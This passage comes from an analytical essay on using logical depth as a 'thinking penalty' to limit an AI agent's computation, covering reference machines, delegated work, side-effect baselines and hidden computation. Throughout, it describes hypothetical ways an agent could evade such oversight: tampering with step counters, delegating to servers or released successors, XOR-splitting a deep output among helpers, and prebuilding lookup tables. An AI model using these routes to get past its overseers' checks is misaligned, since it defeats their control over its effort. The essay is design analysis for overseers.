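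One could replace K(x) with a computable estimate, such as the size of a compressed file, but Vereshchagin and Shen prove a limit on such estimates. For any computable estimate of Kolmogorov complexity that always gives a value and never gives one that is too low, there is a computable time limit, depending only on the length of x, for which Kᵗ(x) is never larger than the estimate. So no such estimate does better than a search that stops each program at some time limit. If all the short programs for a string run past that limit, the estimate will be larger than their lengths.

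Other versions of computational depth use a measure of Leonid Levin's, which adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length and takes the smallest total. Subtracting K(x) from this total gives about 20 for the million zeros and the million coin tosses, and about 40 for the digits of π, since a trillion is about 2⁴⁰. Although this scale can distinguish a second of computing from a century, the differences are small because each doubling of the work adds at most one bit. Changing the reference machine may lengthen or shorten programs by thousands of bits, which could hide the gap between 20 and 40.

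A measure of depth becomes easier to compute if it allows fewer ways for an output to have been produced. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (Qiu, Wang and Xu, 2026) considers a finite database of facts with fixed rules of inference, and measures how much derivation it takes to answer a query from the stored facts. If a database stores only who is whose parent, identifying a great-grandmother takes several inferences. Storing grandparents as well takes more space but shortens the derivation. The measure is computable because the facts and rules are finite and known. Qiu and colleagues do not claim that it generally equals execution time, and it would give the wrong depth for an agent that reached the answer by a route outside those rules.

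### Timing decompression and small machines

Hector Zenil and others have estimated the depth of images by timing how long their compressed files take to decompress. The compressed file is used as a substitute for the shortest program that produces the image, and decompressing it is treated as running that program. An image of a single color compresses to almost nothing and decompresses quickly. Random pixels hardly compress, so decompressing them is mostly copying. An image with more intricate patterns should take longer than either.

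Decompression time reflects only the regularities the compressor finds. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015), in *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, acknowledge that ordinary compressors detect statistical patterns such as repetition but miss the regularity in the digits of π. A compressor would store those digits almost verbatim, and the file would expand as fast as a file of random data. Common formats also expand at a fairly steady rate, so the time depends mostly on the size of the output. An image that took a month to compute could expand in milliseconds. The method measures how complicated the compressor's encoding is, which may be useful for sorting images but doesn't estimate the computation that produced them.

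Compressors perform badly on short sequences, so Zenil and colleagues use a different method for them. They ran a sample of about 2.8 trillion Turing machines, each with five states and two symbols, on a blank tape and recorded what each one printed and how many steps it took. A sequence that many machines print has a high estimated algorithmic probability, and so a low estimated complexity. A sequence's estimated depth is the running time of the smallest and fastest machine that prints it.

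Zenil and colleagues applied this to three earlier sets of animal experiments, on communication between foraging ants, the flight paths of fruit flies, and competition among rodents. The estimates agreed with the original findings. For example, the flies' behavior was not random even without an external stimulus, while rats behaved randomly when they faced a competitor they could not beat by predicting its moves. Zenil and colleagues suggest that depth can reveal the "computational effort" an animal may invest in its behavior, which is similar to what we would need to measure in an agent to apply a thinking penalty.

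The estimates don't support that interpretation. They count the steps of a tiny machine that prints the sequence, and nothing connects those steps to activity in the animal's brain. If a rat worked hard at predicting its competitor, then gave up and moved at random, its moves would look shallow. The range of the estimates is also narrow, since no five-state machine that halts runs for more than 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can simulate in about a second. Zenil and colleagues also leave out the significance level. Their estimate therefore resembles Bennett's first definition, which can be sensitive to a change of a few bits, and their sequences have at most a few tens of symbols.

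### Predicting hidden reasoning

A more direct way to estimate a language model's effort from its results is to learn the relationship from examples. Some companies that sell access to these models charge for reasoning tokens that customers can't see, so customers can't easily check the bill. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes predicting the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the answer. The predictor learns from cases where the true number is known, including examples from programming, medicine and general problem solving.

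The study compares its method with three others. The first is a small neural network given only the lengths of the prompt and the answer. The second is a language model fine-tuned to predict the reasoning length directly. The third, CoIn, checks the hidden tokens themselves, using a tree of digital fingerprints that an auditor can query. CoIn therefore relies on evidence about the process, while the other methods use only what the customer can see.

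The study's measures of accuracy include the average error on single answers and the error in the total over a whole dataset, which can differ greatly. Suppose two answers took 2,000 and 6,000 hidden tokens, and the predictor estimates 4,000 for each. Both estimates are off by 2,000 tokens, but the total is right. That would be good enough for checking a monthly bill, but a penalty on a particular plan would be based on twice as much thinking as the first answer took, or only two thirds as much as the second took.

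These predictions can succeed where logical depth fails. If a model answers a difficult mathematical question with a single "yes", the answer is shallow even relative to the question, because a program can store it in one bit. A trained predictor may still estimate thousands of tokens, because similar questions have usually taken that many. The estimate reflects how long models like those in the predictor's training data tend to reason about such questions, so it may be wrong for a newer model that reasons more efficiently or one that works unusually. The predictor also gives the same estimate for two runs with the same prompt and answer, even if one used 1,000 hidden tokens and the other used 20,000.

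## Would a fixed reference machine defeat hardware tricks?

Logical depth is hard to estimate, but unlike a step counter, it does not require anyone to trust the agent's hardware. It is defined in terms of the steps of a reference machine that exists only on paper. An agent might move to a chip that multiplies whole matrices in one step, slow down its clock, or tamper with the counter that records its processor steps, but if it still produces the same plan, the plan's depth does not change.

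In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) fix a reference machine because two suitable machines may have different sets of programs, or may take different times to produce the same output from the same program. The agent can't change the machine once it is fixed, but somebody still has to choose it, and a poor choice would bias every measurement.

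### How much depth varies between machines

Bennett told a listener that depth is less independent of the computer than algorithmic complexity is. Changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, but it can change running times by a polynomial. His example is a machine that needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to simulate t steps of another.

Suppose an agent's effort is limited to 10¹² steps, which takes about 17 minutes at a billion steps per second. The formula turns this into about 10²⁴ steps, which would take 32 million years at the same speed. If the slowdown can be quadratic in either direction, an output that is 10¹² steps deep on one machine could have any depth from about 10⁶ to 10²⁴ on another.

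Just moving data can cause a slowdown of this size. A Turing machine with two tapes can copy n bits from one tape to the other in about n steps. A machine with one tape has to carry the bits a few at a time past all the others, which takes on the order of n² steps. For a million bits, the two-tape machine needs about 10⁶ steps and the one-tape machine about 10¹², so copying one file could use up the whole limit.

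No single conversion factor can correct for this, because the slowdown varies between calculations. Suppose the two-tape machine needs 10¹² steps for a calculation that stays within a short stretch of tape, and 10¹⁰ steps for one that keeps moving data over long distances. The one-tape machine might need about 10¹² steps for the first and 10²⁰ for the second. A penalty based on the one-tape machine's step count would discourage the second calculation much more than the first, although the two-tape machine needs only a hundredth as many steps for it.

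Choosing among machines with several tapes narrows the range considerably. A two-tape machine can simulate t steps of a machine with any fixed number of tapes in a constant times t log t steps, and *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* uses such a machine as its reference. The base-2 logarithm of 10¹² is about 40, so a limit of 10¹² steps becomes about 4 × 10¹³, multiplied by a constant that depends on the other machine. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) describes Bennett's stricter requirement that a "fast universal" machine simulate any other machine in time proportional to that machine's running time. Under this requirement, changing the machine multiplies the limit by a constant.

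These comparisons assume that one step does only a limited amount of work. If a machine could square a number of any length in one step, it could start from 2 and reach a number more than a trillion bits long in 40 steps, while a two-tape machine would need more than a trillion steps to write it down. In their comparison of depth with sophistication, Antunes and colleagues mention universal machines that output a verbatim copy of any string in a constant number of steps, so on those machines the record of a million coin tosses has a depth of only a few steps.

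Changing the machine also shifts the significance level. Suppose each of two machines needs 2,000 extra bits to interpret the other's programs. A translated program is then 2,000 bits longer, and the shortest description it is compared with may be 2,000 bits shorter on the new machine. The depth at s = 10,000 on one machine therefore corresponds to a depth between s = 6,000 and s = 14,000 on the other. If there is no shortcut to the digits of π, their depth curve is level over that range and the shift makes no difference. For the 25,000 puzzle answers, another 4,000 bits can store one more bit of 4,000 answers, which halves the search for those puzzles and lowers the total by about 10%. But a string's depth can fall enormously when s rises by a single bit. If such a drop lies between 6,000 and 14,000, the string's depths on the two machines may differ by far more than any fixed polynomial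 allows.

### Serial and parallel machines

How much deeper one object is than another can depend on whether the reference machine is serial or parallel. Lloyd asked Bennett whether the pull-tab from a beer can was as complex as the civilization that produced it. Bennett answered that this depends on the machine and on how much of the world's history the can plausibly required. A moderately parallel machine could simulate everything going on in a civilization at once without slowing down, so plausible byproducts of a beer-can-producing civilization would add nothing to the running time. The civilization would be deeper than the tab only if it contained things that such a civilization was unlikely to produce. The difference could be greater on a serial machine, which has to simulate the processes one after another.

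The number of processors in the reference machine can determine whether the puzzle answers exceed an effort limit. Each of the 25,000 puzzles takes up to 2⁴⁰ tests, or about 1.1 trillion, and none depends on another. A serial machine therefore needs up to 27 quadrillion tests to solve them all. A machine with 25,000 processors can work on every puzzle at once and finish in the time one processor takes to run 1.1 trillion tests. A machine with a million processors can divide each puzzle among 40 of them and finish in the time of about 27 billion tests. Under a limit of 10¹² tests, the answers are too deep on the first two machines and well within the limit on the third.

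Parallel depth reflects the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, while serial depth reflects the total amount of work. An agent can evaluate candidate plans separately, so a penalty on parallel depth would do little to discourage it from examining a million plans at once. Penalizing elapsed time has the same weakness. A thinking penalty therefore needs a serial machine, though a parallel machine is a more natural choice for studying self-organization, since the parts of a physical system all change at the same time.

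### An agent with a quantum computer

The polynomial bounds above apply to classical machines. In *Quantum information science and complex quantum systems*, Nielsen imagines someone who has built a quantum computer and wants to prove it without revealing the design. They could publish the prime factors of all the numbers between 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1,000,000. A quantum computer can find these quickly with Shor's algorithm, so the list is probably shallow on a quantum reference machine. It is deep on a classical machine if no fast classical method exists. Adleman's prime factor was too short to be deep at any useful significance level, but this list is more than three billion bits long and has a very short description.

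If the agent has a quantum computer and the reference machine is classical, the depth of the agent's output can greatly exceed the number of steps the agent took. The slow growth law still limits how fast a classical simulation of the agent could have produced the output, but it no longer gives a lower bound on the agent's own work. An overseer who somehow established that an output was 10³⁰ steps deep could conclude only that the agent had done a vast amount of classical computing or had used a quantum computer, and would have to inspect the hardware to find out which.

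With a quantum reference machine, depth can instead understate the agent's work. An agent that spent years factoring the numbers on ordinary chips would produce the same list, which would now count as shallow. Nielsen thinks it unlikely that anything is deep on a quantum machine but shallow on a classical one, because a quantum computer can also run a fast classical program. Quantum depth is therefore the safer lower bound on work when nobody knows what hardware the agent has, but it misses any work that a quantum computer could have avoided. Nielsen didn't know of any object that is certainly deep on both kinds of machine, but he suggests the output of a long-running quantum cellular automaton as a candidate.

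### A computer with the human genome built in

The contents of a reference machine can also distort depth. Andy Albrecht, in the same discussion as Lloyd, asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". Bennett replied that there is no problem if the operating system counts as part of the program, because the program's length then includes it. If it is part of the computer, he would not call the computer simple. Algorithmic information measured on that computer would still differ from the value on a simple Turing machine by at most a constant, but the constant would be the information content of the genome.

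A constant that large makes depth useless. The genome has about three billion letters, so at two bits per letter it takes up to six billion bits to write down. On Albrecht's computer, a program of a few bits prints it immediately, so the genome is shallow there despite the billions of years of evolution behind it. The significance level would have to be in the billions of bits to be sure that a claim of depth didn't depend on choosing this computer over a simple one, and an output of a million bits can't reach that. With a simple reference machine, a few thousand bits are enough to allow for anything built into it.

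Short outputs remain a problem even then. Gell-Mann commented that constants and polynomials may not matter much for the long messages that interested Bennett. For shorter ones, he wanted the describing system and its language specified at the start, and even then he doubted that absolute quantities could be defined. A 300-word plan takes about 14,000 bits to store as plain text, and English usually compresses to perhaps a quarter of that. Only those few thousand bits could be evidence of how the plan arose, and an interpreter is about as long. The plan's depth may therefore reflect the reference machine more than the agent.

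### Work stored in the agent

Even with a simple reference machine, an agent may have an equivalent of the "H" key. An agent with an endgame table can print a million entries by looking them up. If no shortcut exists, those entries are deep, because the reference machine has no table and must calculate them from the rules of chess. Trained weights can have the same effect. This is consistent with the slow growth law, because the agent was already deep when it started.

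The framework that Sunehag published in October 2026 deals with stored work by giving the reference machine a smaller role. One fixed machine, U₀, measures the lengths of descriptions, but the work is that of the system under evaluation, starting from its stored state r. The system receives a public context x, such as a chess position, and an input p, such as a hint. Its least work is

w_r(λ) = min { Work(r; x, p) : |p| ≤ λ and the output is good enough }

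where λ is the maximum length of the input. To define depth, Sunehag sets this maximum to C + s, where C is the length of the shortest program that makes U₀ produce an acceptable output from x, and s is a small margin:

d_r(s) = w_r(C + s)

This is the near-shortest version of logical depth, given x, if the system is U₀ itself with nothing stored, its work is the number of steps it takes, and only one output is acceptable.

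Replacing U₀ with another simple machine now shifts s by a constant and does not affect the time, because the running time of U₀ is not counted. But the agent's hardware matters again. If each matrix multiplication counts as one operation, an agent can reduce its measured work by moving to the matrix chip.

Suppose that without an endgame table, a chess engine needs a billion steps to find the best move in a position, but with the table it needs only a thousand. Sunehag calls the table work-reducing information, because adding it to the stored state lowers the least work needed while everything else stays the same. In his terms, a system's grasp is the performance it can reach with each amount of work at a fixed λ. Within a million steps, only the engine with the table can find the best move, so the table improves its grasp of endgames. A hint about the position might save just as much work,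 but it counts as input, not as part of the engine's state. If λ is large enough to allow such hints, the table may save nothing.

Building the table is a separate task. Sunehag defines acquisition depth as the depth of producing a state with some required ability from an earlier state. If the table takes 10¹⁵ steps to build and saves about a billion steps per position, it has saved as many steps as it took to build after about a million positions. For a language model, acquisition depth depends heavily on the starting point, since fine-tuning a trained model can take far less work than training a new one.

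Logical depth is evidence of the total past work behind an output, whoever did it. Sunehag's depth is the least work a particular system needs to produce the output on this occasion. A long extract from an endgame table may have high logical depth but little depth in Sunehag's sense.

Another of his examples shows that the reverse can also happen. In a row of cells containing 0 or 1, each cell adds its right neighbor's value to its own at every step and drops any carry. After two steps, the neighbor's value has been added twice and cancels out, so the cell contains the sum of its original value and that of the cell two places to the right. By repeated doubling, after 2ⁿ steps a cell contains the sum of its original value and that of the cell 2ⁿ places to the right. A program that simulates every step needs about 550 billion updates to work out one cell after 2²⁰ steps. A program that uses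 the shortcut only has to scan about a million cells and add the first to the last. A system that stores only the simulator, and receives no hint, has to do all the updates. But any economical program can set the logical depth, including one that uses the shortcut, so the whole final row is shallow relative to the starting row even if an agent computed it the slow way.

A thinking penalty should mostly cover work on the current task, because a penalty on all past work would count a model's entire training every time it answered a question. But an agent could avoid a penalty on current work alone by building lookup tables beforehand. The designer would therefore also have to count preparation, which requires a record of what the agent built and when.

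Relative depth is a compromise that takes the agent's stored state as given but still counts time on the reference machine, so changing the chip makes no difference. However, the overseer needs a copy of everything the agent had stored when it began, including its weights and files. Even then, the overseer can learn at most how much work would have been enough to produce the output from that state, and the agent may have done more.

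Sunehag compares two ways to run a language model to show why the work actually done must be observed. Models often keep a cache of intermediate results for text they have already processed. One system keeps this cache between runs, while the other rebuilds it from the same stored text at the start of each run. Rebuilding adds a fixed amount of work, C, and leaves the rest of the run unchanged. With the same random choices, both systems therefore produce the same answer, and the extra work appears only in a record of the run.

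## Would it catch work that the agent delegates?

Logical depth counts delegated work. An ephemeris is equally deep whether the agent calculates it or pays a data center to do so. *Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* (2026) explains that depth is a property of an end state, determined by the easiest way to reach that state, not by how it was actually reached. The designer of a thinking penalty therefore doesn't have to list every kind of server, subordinate or successor an agent might use.

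Depth makes no reference to any particular agent, so an agent can't reduce it by letting go of a helper. Many proposed limits on AI systems' side effects lack this advantage. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews penalties on changes in what an agent can achieve. Some of these discourage the agent from becoming more powerful, but they refer only to its own states and actions. The agent can get around them by building a second agent and giving up control of it, because the second agent's growing power then doesn't count as the first one's.

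Delegated work counts only if its output appears in the measured result and takes up more bits there than the significance level. If the server compares a million routes and returns only the number of the best one, its answer is 20 bits long, and a program of nearly minimal length can contain that number instead of computing it.

### Depth that was already there

Because depth doesn't depend on who did the computing, it also doesn't measure how much of the computing an agent is responsible for. An agent that copies a library onto a new disk produces something very deep with almost no work. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* notes that replicating a string, or padding it with zeros or random digits, hardly changes its depth. The disk is therefore about as deep as the library, and the two together are hardly deeper than either.

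An agent's output can be very deep even if it copies much less than a library. Bennett thought that deep objects typically contaminate whatever they interact with, as his beer-can pull-tab did the ground, and that this suggested little depth is ever destroyed. If he is right, nearly everything an agent delivers will be extremely deep. A long report that mentions cities, companies and prices is plausible only as a product of biological and cultural evolution, whether the agent spent a second or a century writing it.

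Subtracting the world's depth before the job from its depth afterwards would not isolate the agent's share. If the world was 10⁴⁰ steps deep and the job took 10¹⁵ steps, nobody could estimate the two depths accurately enough for their difference to be meaningful. On a parallel reference machine, the job might also run alongside everything else and add nothing to the depth.

Relative depth avoids the subtraction by giving the program a record of the earlier world as input, without counting that record toward the program's length. The program can then copy the library from the record by specifying its location, which takes only about 67 bits even if the record is 10²⁰ bits long. But people and other machines keep computing while the agent works, and the record doesn't contain their results.

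### Three baselines for a sailing plan

Researchers who try to limit side effects have a similar problem, since they need a baseline to compare the world with after the agent acts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

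Suppose a shipping company asks an agent for a sailing plan, and ten days later the agent delivers a file with three long parts:

- tide tables from an archive, which somebody calculated decades ago in 10¹⁸ steps;
- a wave forecast, which a weather office calculated in 10¹⁷ steps and published during the ten days for its own purposes;
- a route plan, which a server rented by the agent calculated in 10¹⁵ steps.

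The agent itself ran for only 10⁹ steps. If no part has a shortcut and the reference machine is serial, the file's depth depends on the baseline as follows.

| Supplied free of charge | Parts that still count | Depth of the file |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | tables, forecast and route plan | about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| The starting state | forecast and route plan | about 10¹⁷ |
| The world if the agent had never acted | route plan | about 10¹⁵ |
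| The world if the agent had skipped its last action | none | roughly the time to copy the file |

The starting-state baseline counts the weather office's work against the agent. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate the same error in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent is penalized for it even though the customer caused it. In their experiments, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt.

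The inaction baseline gives the right figure for the sailing plan, but the overseer can't observe the world in which the agent did nothing and has to predict it. Suppose the agent's instructions led one of the company's ships to send the weather office a slightly different wind reading, which changed the forecast the office published. Weather is chaotic, so for the later days of the forecast, knowing one version may save very little work in calculating the other. The real forecast would then be deep relative to the hypothetical one, and 10¹⁷ steps would again count against the agent. Naiff and Goel describe a similar problem with side effects. Lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. They conclude that a measure of side effects should include only those that are somewhat predictable.

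The inaction baseline can also fail to count work that the agent did commission. If two agents independently order the same route plan, the plan would still exist if either one had done nothing, so it would count against neither. Inaction may itself cause a lot of computing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing is not always a safe policy. If the agent already manages the company's ships and suddenly stops, the staff might have to work out an emergency plan. The baseline would contain that plan, so the agent could use it without penalty.

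The stepwise baseline misses almost all delegated work. Right after the agent sends its order to the server, the world differs from the baseline only by that short message. Once the server has finished, the route plan would exist even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the computation behind the plan isn't counted. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will later drop it. The vase is still intact right after the action, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too.

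They solve this by comparing what happens when both worlds run on with the agent inactive. The server finishes the route plan in one future but not in the other, so the plan's computation is counted against the agent when it places the order. However, if there is no faster way to compute the plan, predicting it when the agent places the order also takes about 10¹⁵ steps. The comparison also gives less weight to later events. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a difference that appears after 500 steps keeps less than 1% of its weight, so a slow enough delegated job would hardly count.

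Penalizing each action separately also gives the agent no credit for undoing one. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that undoing an effect is sometimes desirable, for example when it prevents delayed damage, and that the stepwise method fails to distinguish those cases from harmful ones. An agent that has ordered an unnecessary calculation should cancel it. Under the inaction baseline, a calculation that the server never finishes adds little to the final depth. Under the stepwise baseline with predicted futures, the agent has already received the penalty for the whole calculation, and canceling does not reduce it.

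For the sailing plan, the overseer could avoid hypothetical worlds by supplying everything that others actually computed during the ten days. The forecast would then not count toward the plan's depth, but neither would the server's route plan, since another party computed that too. To count the route plan and not the forecast, the overseer needs to know that the agent ordered only the route plan, which requires a record of the process.

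### A deep string in two shallow parts

Even with a satisfactory baseline, the overseer has to decide which outputs to measure together, because two shallow strings can reveal a deep one when combined. Bennett's example of this uses the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. In the table, eight bits represent a deep string x, though a real one would have to be far longer.

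| String | Bits |
|---|---|
| x, a deep string | 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 |
| r, coin tosses | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 |
| y, the exclusive-or of x and r | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 |

Writing 1 where r and y differ and 0 where they agree recovers x, which is 11010010. But y alone gives no information about x. For any x, the 256 possible values of r are equally likely and each produces a different y, so all 256 values of y are equally likely too.

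Let x be the million binary digits of π that start at the trillionth. One helper delivers r and another delivers y. An overseer who inspects them separately will almost certainly see two incompressible strings, each about a million steps deep. The print program for both strings together has about two million bits, but a program that contains r, calculates x and combines them to get y needs only about 1,001,000. The print program is therefore compressible by about 999,000 bits. A short, fast program can extract x from the pair, so by the slow growth law the pair is over a trillion steps deep if there is no shortcut to the digits.

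Inspecting outputs in pairs doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can divide x among more helpers. Nine helpers could each deliver a string of coin tosses, and a tenth could deliver the exclusive-or of x with all nine strings. Any nine of the ten strings are indistinguishable from coin tosses, and only all ten together reveal x.

Some strings are deep as a whole but shallow in each half without anyone having disguised them. Bédard discusses antistochastic strings, for which any program much shorter than the string takes extremely long to produce it. If such a string has a million bits and a Kolmogorov complexity of 600,000, each half is incompressible and therefore shallow. Alexey Milovanov proved that any 600,000 of its bits, plus a few bits of advice, are enough to restore the other 400,000. The whole string is deep even on the busy beaver scale, so no feasible process is likely to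 make one from a shallow start. A real agent that wanted to hide its helpers' work would have to use something like the exclusive-or.

Measuring everything together requires access to all of it. If r is a public file, the overseer can include it in the baseline, and y is then deep relative to it. If r is a key on somebody's private computer, y looks like coin tosses. Even when both strings are public, the order in which they appear determines whose string counts as deep. Suppose a person generates r honestly, the agent reads it in private and publishes y, and the person publishes r a month later. The person's r, rather than the agent's y, then counts as deep relative to what was already public.

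### Checking a chain of outputs

An overseer who compares each output only with the one before it, to avoid measuring everything at once, can miss deep work because relative shallowness is not transitive. A chain of shallow steps can lead to something deep relative to the start, as the exclusive-or construction shows. Suppose the agent publishes r, then a million zeros, and then y. The zeros are shallow relative to r because a short loop writes them. The string y is shallow relative to the zeros because they don't help describe it, and a program that simply prints y is about as short as any other that produces it. But y is as deep relative to r as the digits of π that result from taking the exclusive-or of r and y.

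The rule does hold if the overseer compares each output with all the earlier ones together. In the example, the overseer would then measure y relative to both r and the zeros and discover the depth. For two outputs x and y and a starting world w, the cumulative rule is as follows, apart from small corrections to the times and significance levels:

D(x, y | w) at level s₁ + s₂ ≤ D(x | w) at level s₁ + D(y | w, x) at level s₂

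To see why, suppose that fast programs supply at least one part in 2^(s₁) of the algorithmic probability of x given w, and at least one part in 2^(s₂) of the algorithmic probability of y given w and x. If the monkey types a fast program for x and then a fast program for y, the machine produces both strings in about the sum of the two times. The probability of the pair is roughly the probability of x times the probability of y given x, so the combined programs supply at least about one part in 2^(s₁ + s₂) of it.

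Adding the significance levels makes this guarantee weak for long chains. Suppose an agent delivers the million digits of π in 2,000 pieces of 500 bits, and the overseer checks each piece at a level of 1,000 bits. The print program for each piece is shorter than 1,000 bits, so it can't be compressed by 1,000 bits, and every piece passes. The rule then guarantees only that the whole string is shallow at a level of about two million bits, which is true of any string of that length. The whole string may still be over a trillion steps deep at a level of 1,000 bits.

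Checking link by link can also greatly exaggerate the work. Suppose an agent picks two large random primes, publishes their product, and then publishes the primes the next day. If factoring is hard, the primes are deep relative to the product, because a short but slow program can find them. But the agent only multiplied them, and the two outputs together are shallow, since a program that contains the primes can quickly produce both.

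Bédard proves a chain rule that works in both directions, but only on the busy beaver scale. Under a given time limit, the shortest program for a pair (x, y) is about as long as the shortest program for x plus the shortest program for y given x. His proof recovers the two shorter programs by listing exponentially many candidates, which takes negligible time on that scale but would be impossible in practice. For work an agent could do, the overseer has to measure all the outputs together, relative to the world at the start. This can detect the hidden digits and doesn't overstate the work behind the primes, but it gives a single figure for the whole chain and doesn't show which helper did the work.

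### Successors and later human thought

The overseer also has to choose when to measure. Measuring at delivery counts a helper's work if the result already includes what the helper produced, but it misses the work of a successor that starts afterwards. A reader of *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* pointed out that an agent that only wants its own thinking to be efficient could build a copy of itself without that constraint. The copy's code may be short and quick to write, in which case it would be shallow at delivery even if the copy then ran for years. The reader thought it would be hard to make the agent care about the efficiency of every agent it creates or helps to create, and that doing so might limit what the agent could do.

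If the overseer waits a year, the successor's results will count. But by then people will also have used the sailing plan, and some of their own work will exist only because of it. For example, a naval architect might have spent months designing a hull for the new route. Relative to the world in which the agent never acted, both the successor's results and the hull design are new and possibly deep. Kinniment raised this difficulty about holding an agent responsible for its delegates.

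Causal dependence alone doesn't distinguish the successor's calculations from the architect's either. *Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation* describes a computation as a graph in which one event leads to another if the second uses the first one's output. In a graph of the year after delivery, both sets of calculations follow from the agent's actions.

A rule that counted only the computation of helpers under the agent's control would exempt a successor that the agent had deliberately released. Naiff and Goel describe the same loophole in penalties on an agent's power. Exempting all human thought would let the agent hire people to do its thinking, including people who then rent servers. A rule based on purpose seems closer to what the designer wants, since the agent launched the successor to pursue its goal and probably never considered the architect. But applying that rule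 requires evidence about the agent's plans, which its outputs may not contain.

A cutoff at delivery is easier to apply because it requires no judgment about control or purpose. It counts the server's route plan and excludes the architect's later work. It also counts human help received before delivery. If a captain spends a day writing detailed advice at the agent's request, the advice may add depth to the plan, though a one-word answer adds none. The cutoff does not cover successors, so the designer would need a separate restriction on launching them.

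## Would it catch computation that stays inside the agent?

An agent can hide its thinking without renting a server, by computing for as long as it likes on its own chip and then delivering something short. A short output may have taken a great deal of computing to produce, but it can be only weak evidence of that computing, because a fast program that simply contains the output and prints it is never much longer than the output.

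### The limit on evidence

Take an output x of n bits. Its print program has n bits plus a small overhead, and it finishes almost at once. Like any program for x, it has no description shorter than K(x), apart from a constant, so it is compressible by at most

n − K(x) + overhead

bits. At any significance level above this, it counts as economical and x is shallow. *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* gives the same limit and finds that depth there has fallen to the order of n log n steps, the time its reference machine takes to copy x.

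The print program still works when the machine can also read the prior state of the world, w, so relative depth has a limit of n − K(x | w) + overhead. This can be much higher than the limit without w, since a short program may be able to compute from w an output that looks random on its own. But K(x | w) is never negative, so the limit never exceeds n by more than the overhead. An n-bit output can therefore be evidence of past thinking at odds of at most about 2ⁿ to one, however long the agent thought.

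### A 40-bit password

Suppose somebody chooses a password of 40 random bits and publishes its hash, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate from the password but hard to reverse. An agent finds the password and delivers it. Because the bits are random, the print program for the password on its own is almost certainly about as short as any other program that outputs it, so the password is shallow.

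Given the hash, the password has a much shorter description. A program can try all 40-bit candidates in turn, hash each one, and stop when the result matches. This takes up to 2⁴⁰ trials, or about 1.1 trillion. A program that also contains the first k bits of the password needs at most 2^(40−k) trials. But that program can be compressed by about k bits, because the full search can find the password and supply those bits. It therefore counts as economical only if k is less than the significance level s. If no method is better than search, the password's depth at that level is about 2^(40−s) trials.

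| Significance level s | Depth in trials | Time at a million trials per second | Chance that so few trials succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1.1 billion | 18 minutes | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | about a million | one second | about 1 in a million |
| 40 | 1 | a millionth of a second | about 1 in 1.1 trillion |

The last column shows why a stricter standard for ruling out luck lets an overseer infer fewer trials. An agent that tests 2^(40−s) candidates at random has one chance in 2ˢ of hitting the password. An overseer who rules out luck at odds of a thousand to one can conclude that the agent made about a billion trials, but at a million to one can conclude only that it made about a million.

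Sunehag's search example gives the same formula. Given the first λ bits of an n-bit target, his procedure needs 2^(n−λ) tests, which is the password's depth if n is 40 and λ is s. If the procedure is limited to w tests, it needs n − log₂ w bits of help, rounded up. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* describes computational depth as a way to capture this tradeoff between help and computing time. With a limit of 2³⁰ tests, the computational depth of the password relative to its hash is ten bits.

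These figures ignore the length of the search instructions. If the instructions take c bits and the significance level is s bits, Sunehag's lower bound on depth guarantees only 2^(40−c−s) tests, which is a single test when c = 30 and s = 10. With the few thousand bits of overhead that Bennett considers typical, the bound guarantees nothing for one password. A thousand passwords, each found from a separate hash, would be much better evidence. At a significance level of 3,000 bits, an economical program could contain three bits of each password, but it would still need 2³⁷ trials per password, or about 137 trillion in all.

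If the hash took a million times as many steps to calculate, every depth in the table would be a million times greater, but the chance of a lucky guess would stay the same.

### One answer and a hundred

A yes-or-no answer is one bit long, so apart from the overhead it is shallow at any significance level above one bit. An agent could think about a mathematical question for a century and answer "yes", and the answer would still be shallow, because a coin toss would produce it half the time.

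Now suppose the agent correctly answers a hundred such questions, each of which takes a billion steps to work out, and there is no shortcut. Guessing would get them all right one time in 2¹⁰⁰, so the limit on significance rises to about 100 bits. At level s, an economical program can contain about s of the answers but must calculate the rest, so the batch is about (100 − s) billion steps deep. At s = 20, or odds of a million to one, the batch is still evidence of 80 billion of the 100 billion steps. The password at the same level was evidence of only a millionth of the full search, because each bit of help halves the search for a password but saves only one of the hundred questions here.

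Mistakes weaken this evidence. If ten of the hundred answers are wrong, a program that reproduces the agent's answers by calculating the right ones must also list which ten to reverse. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten questions from a hundred, so the list takes about 44 bits, which leaves about 56 bits of evidence. This agrees with the chance of guessing at least 90 answers correctly, which is about 2^(−56). With 75 correct answers, only about 22 bits remain. A hundred wrong answers are as deep as a hundred right ones, since a program can calculate the right answers and reverse them all.

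The questions also have to be hard for every quick method. If a rule of thumb gets 90 of the 100 right almost instantly, a fast program can produce all the answers from the rule and a list of its ten failures. The batch is then shallow at any level above about 44 bits plus the length of the rule. The overseer must measure the answers together, as with outputs split among helpers, and must know which are correct. Checking a password takes one hash, but checking a "yes" that comes without a proof may take as long as working out the answer.

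### Work that leaves no trace

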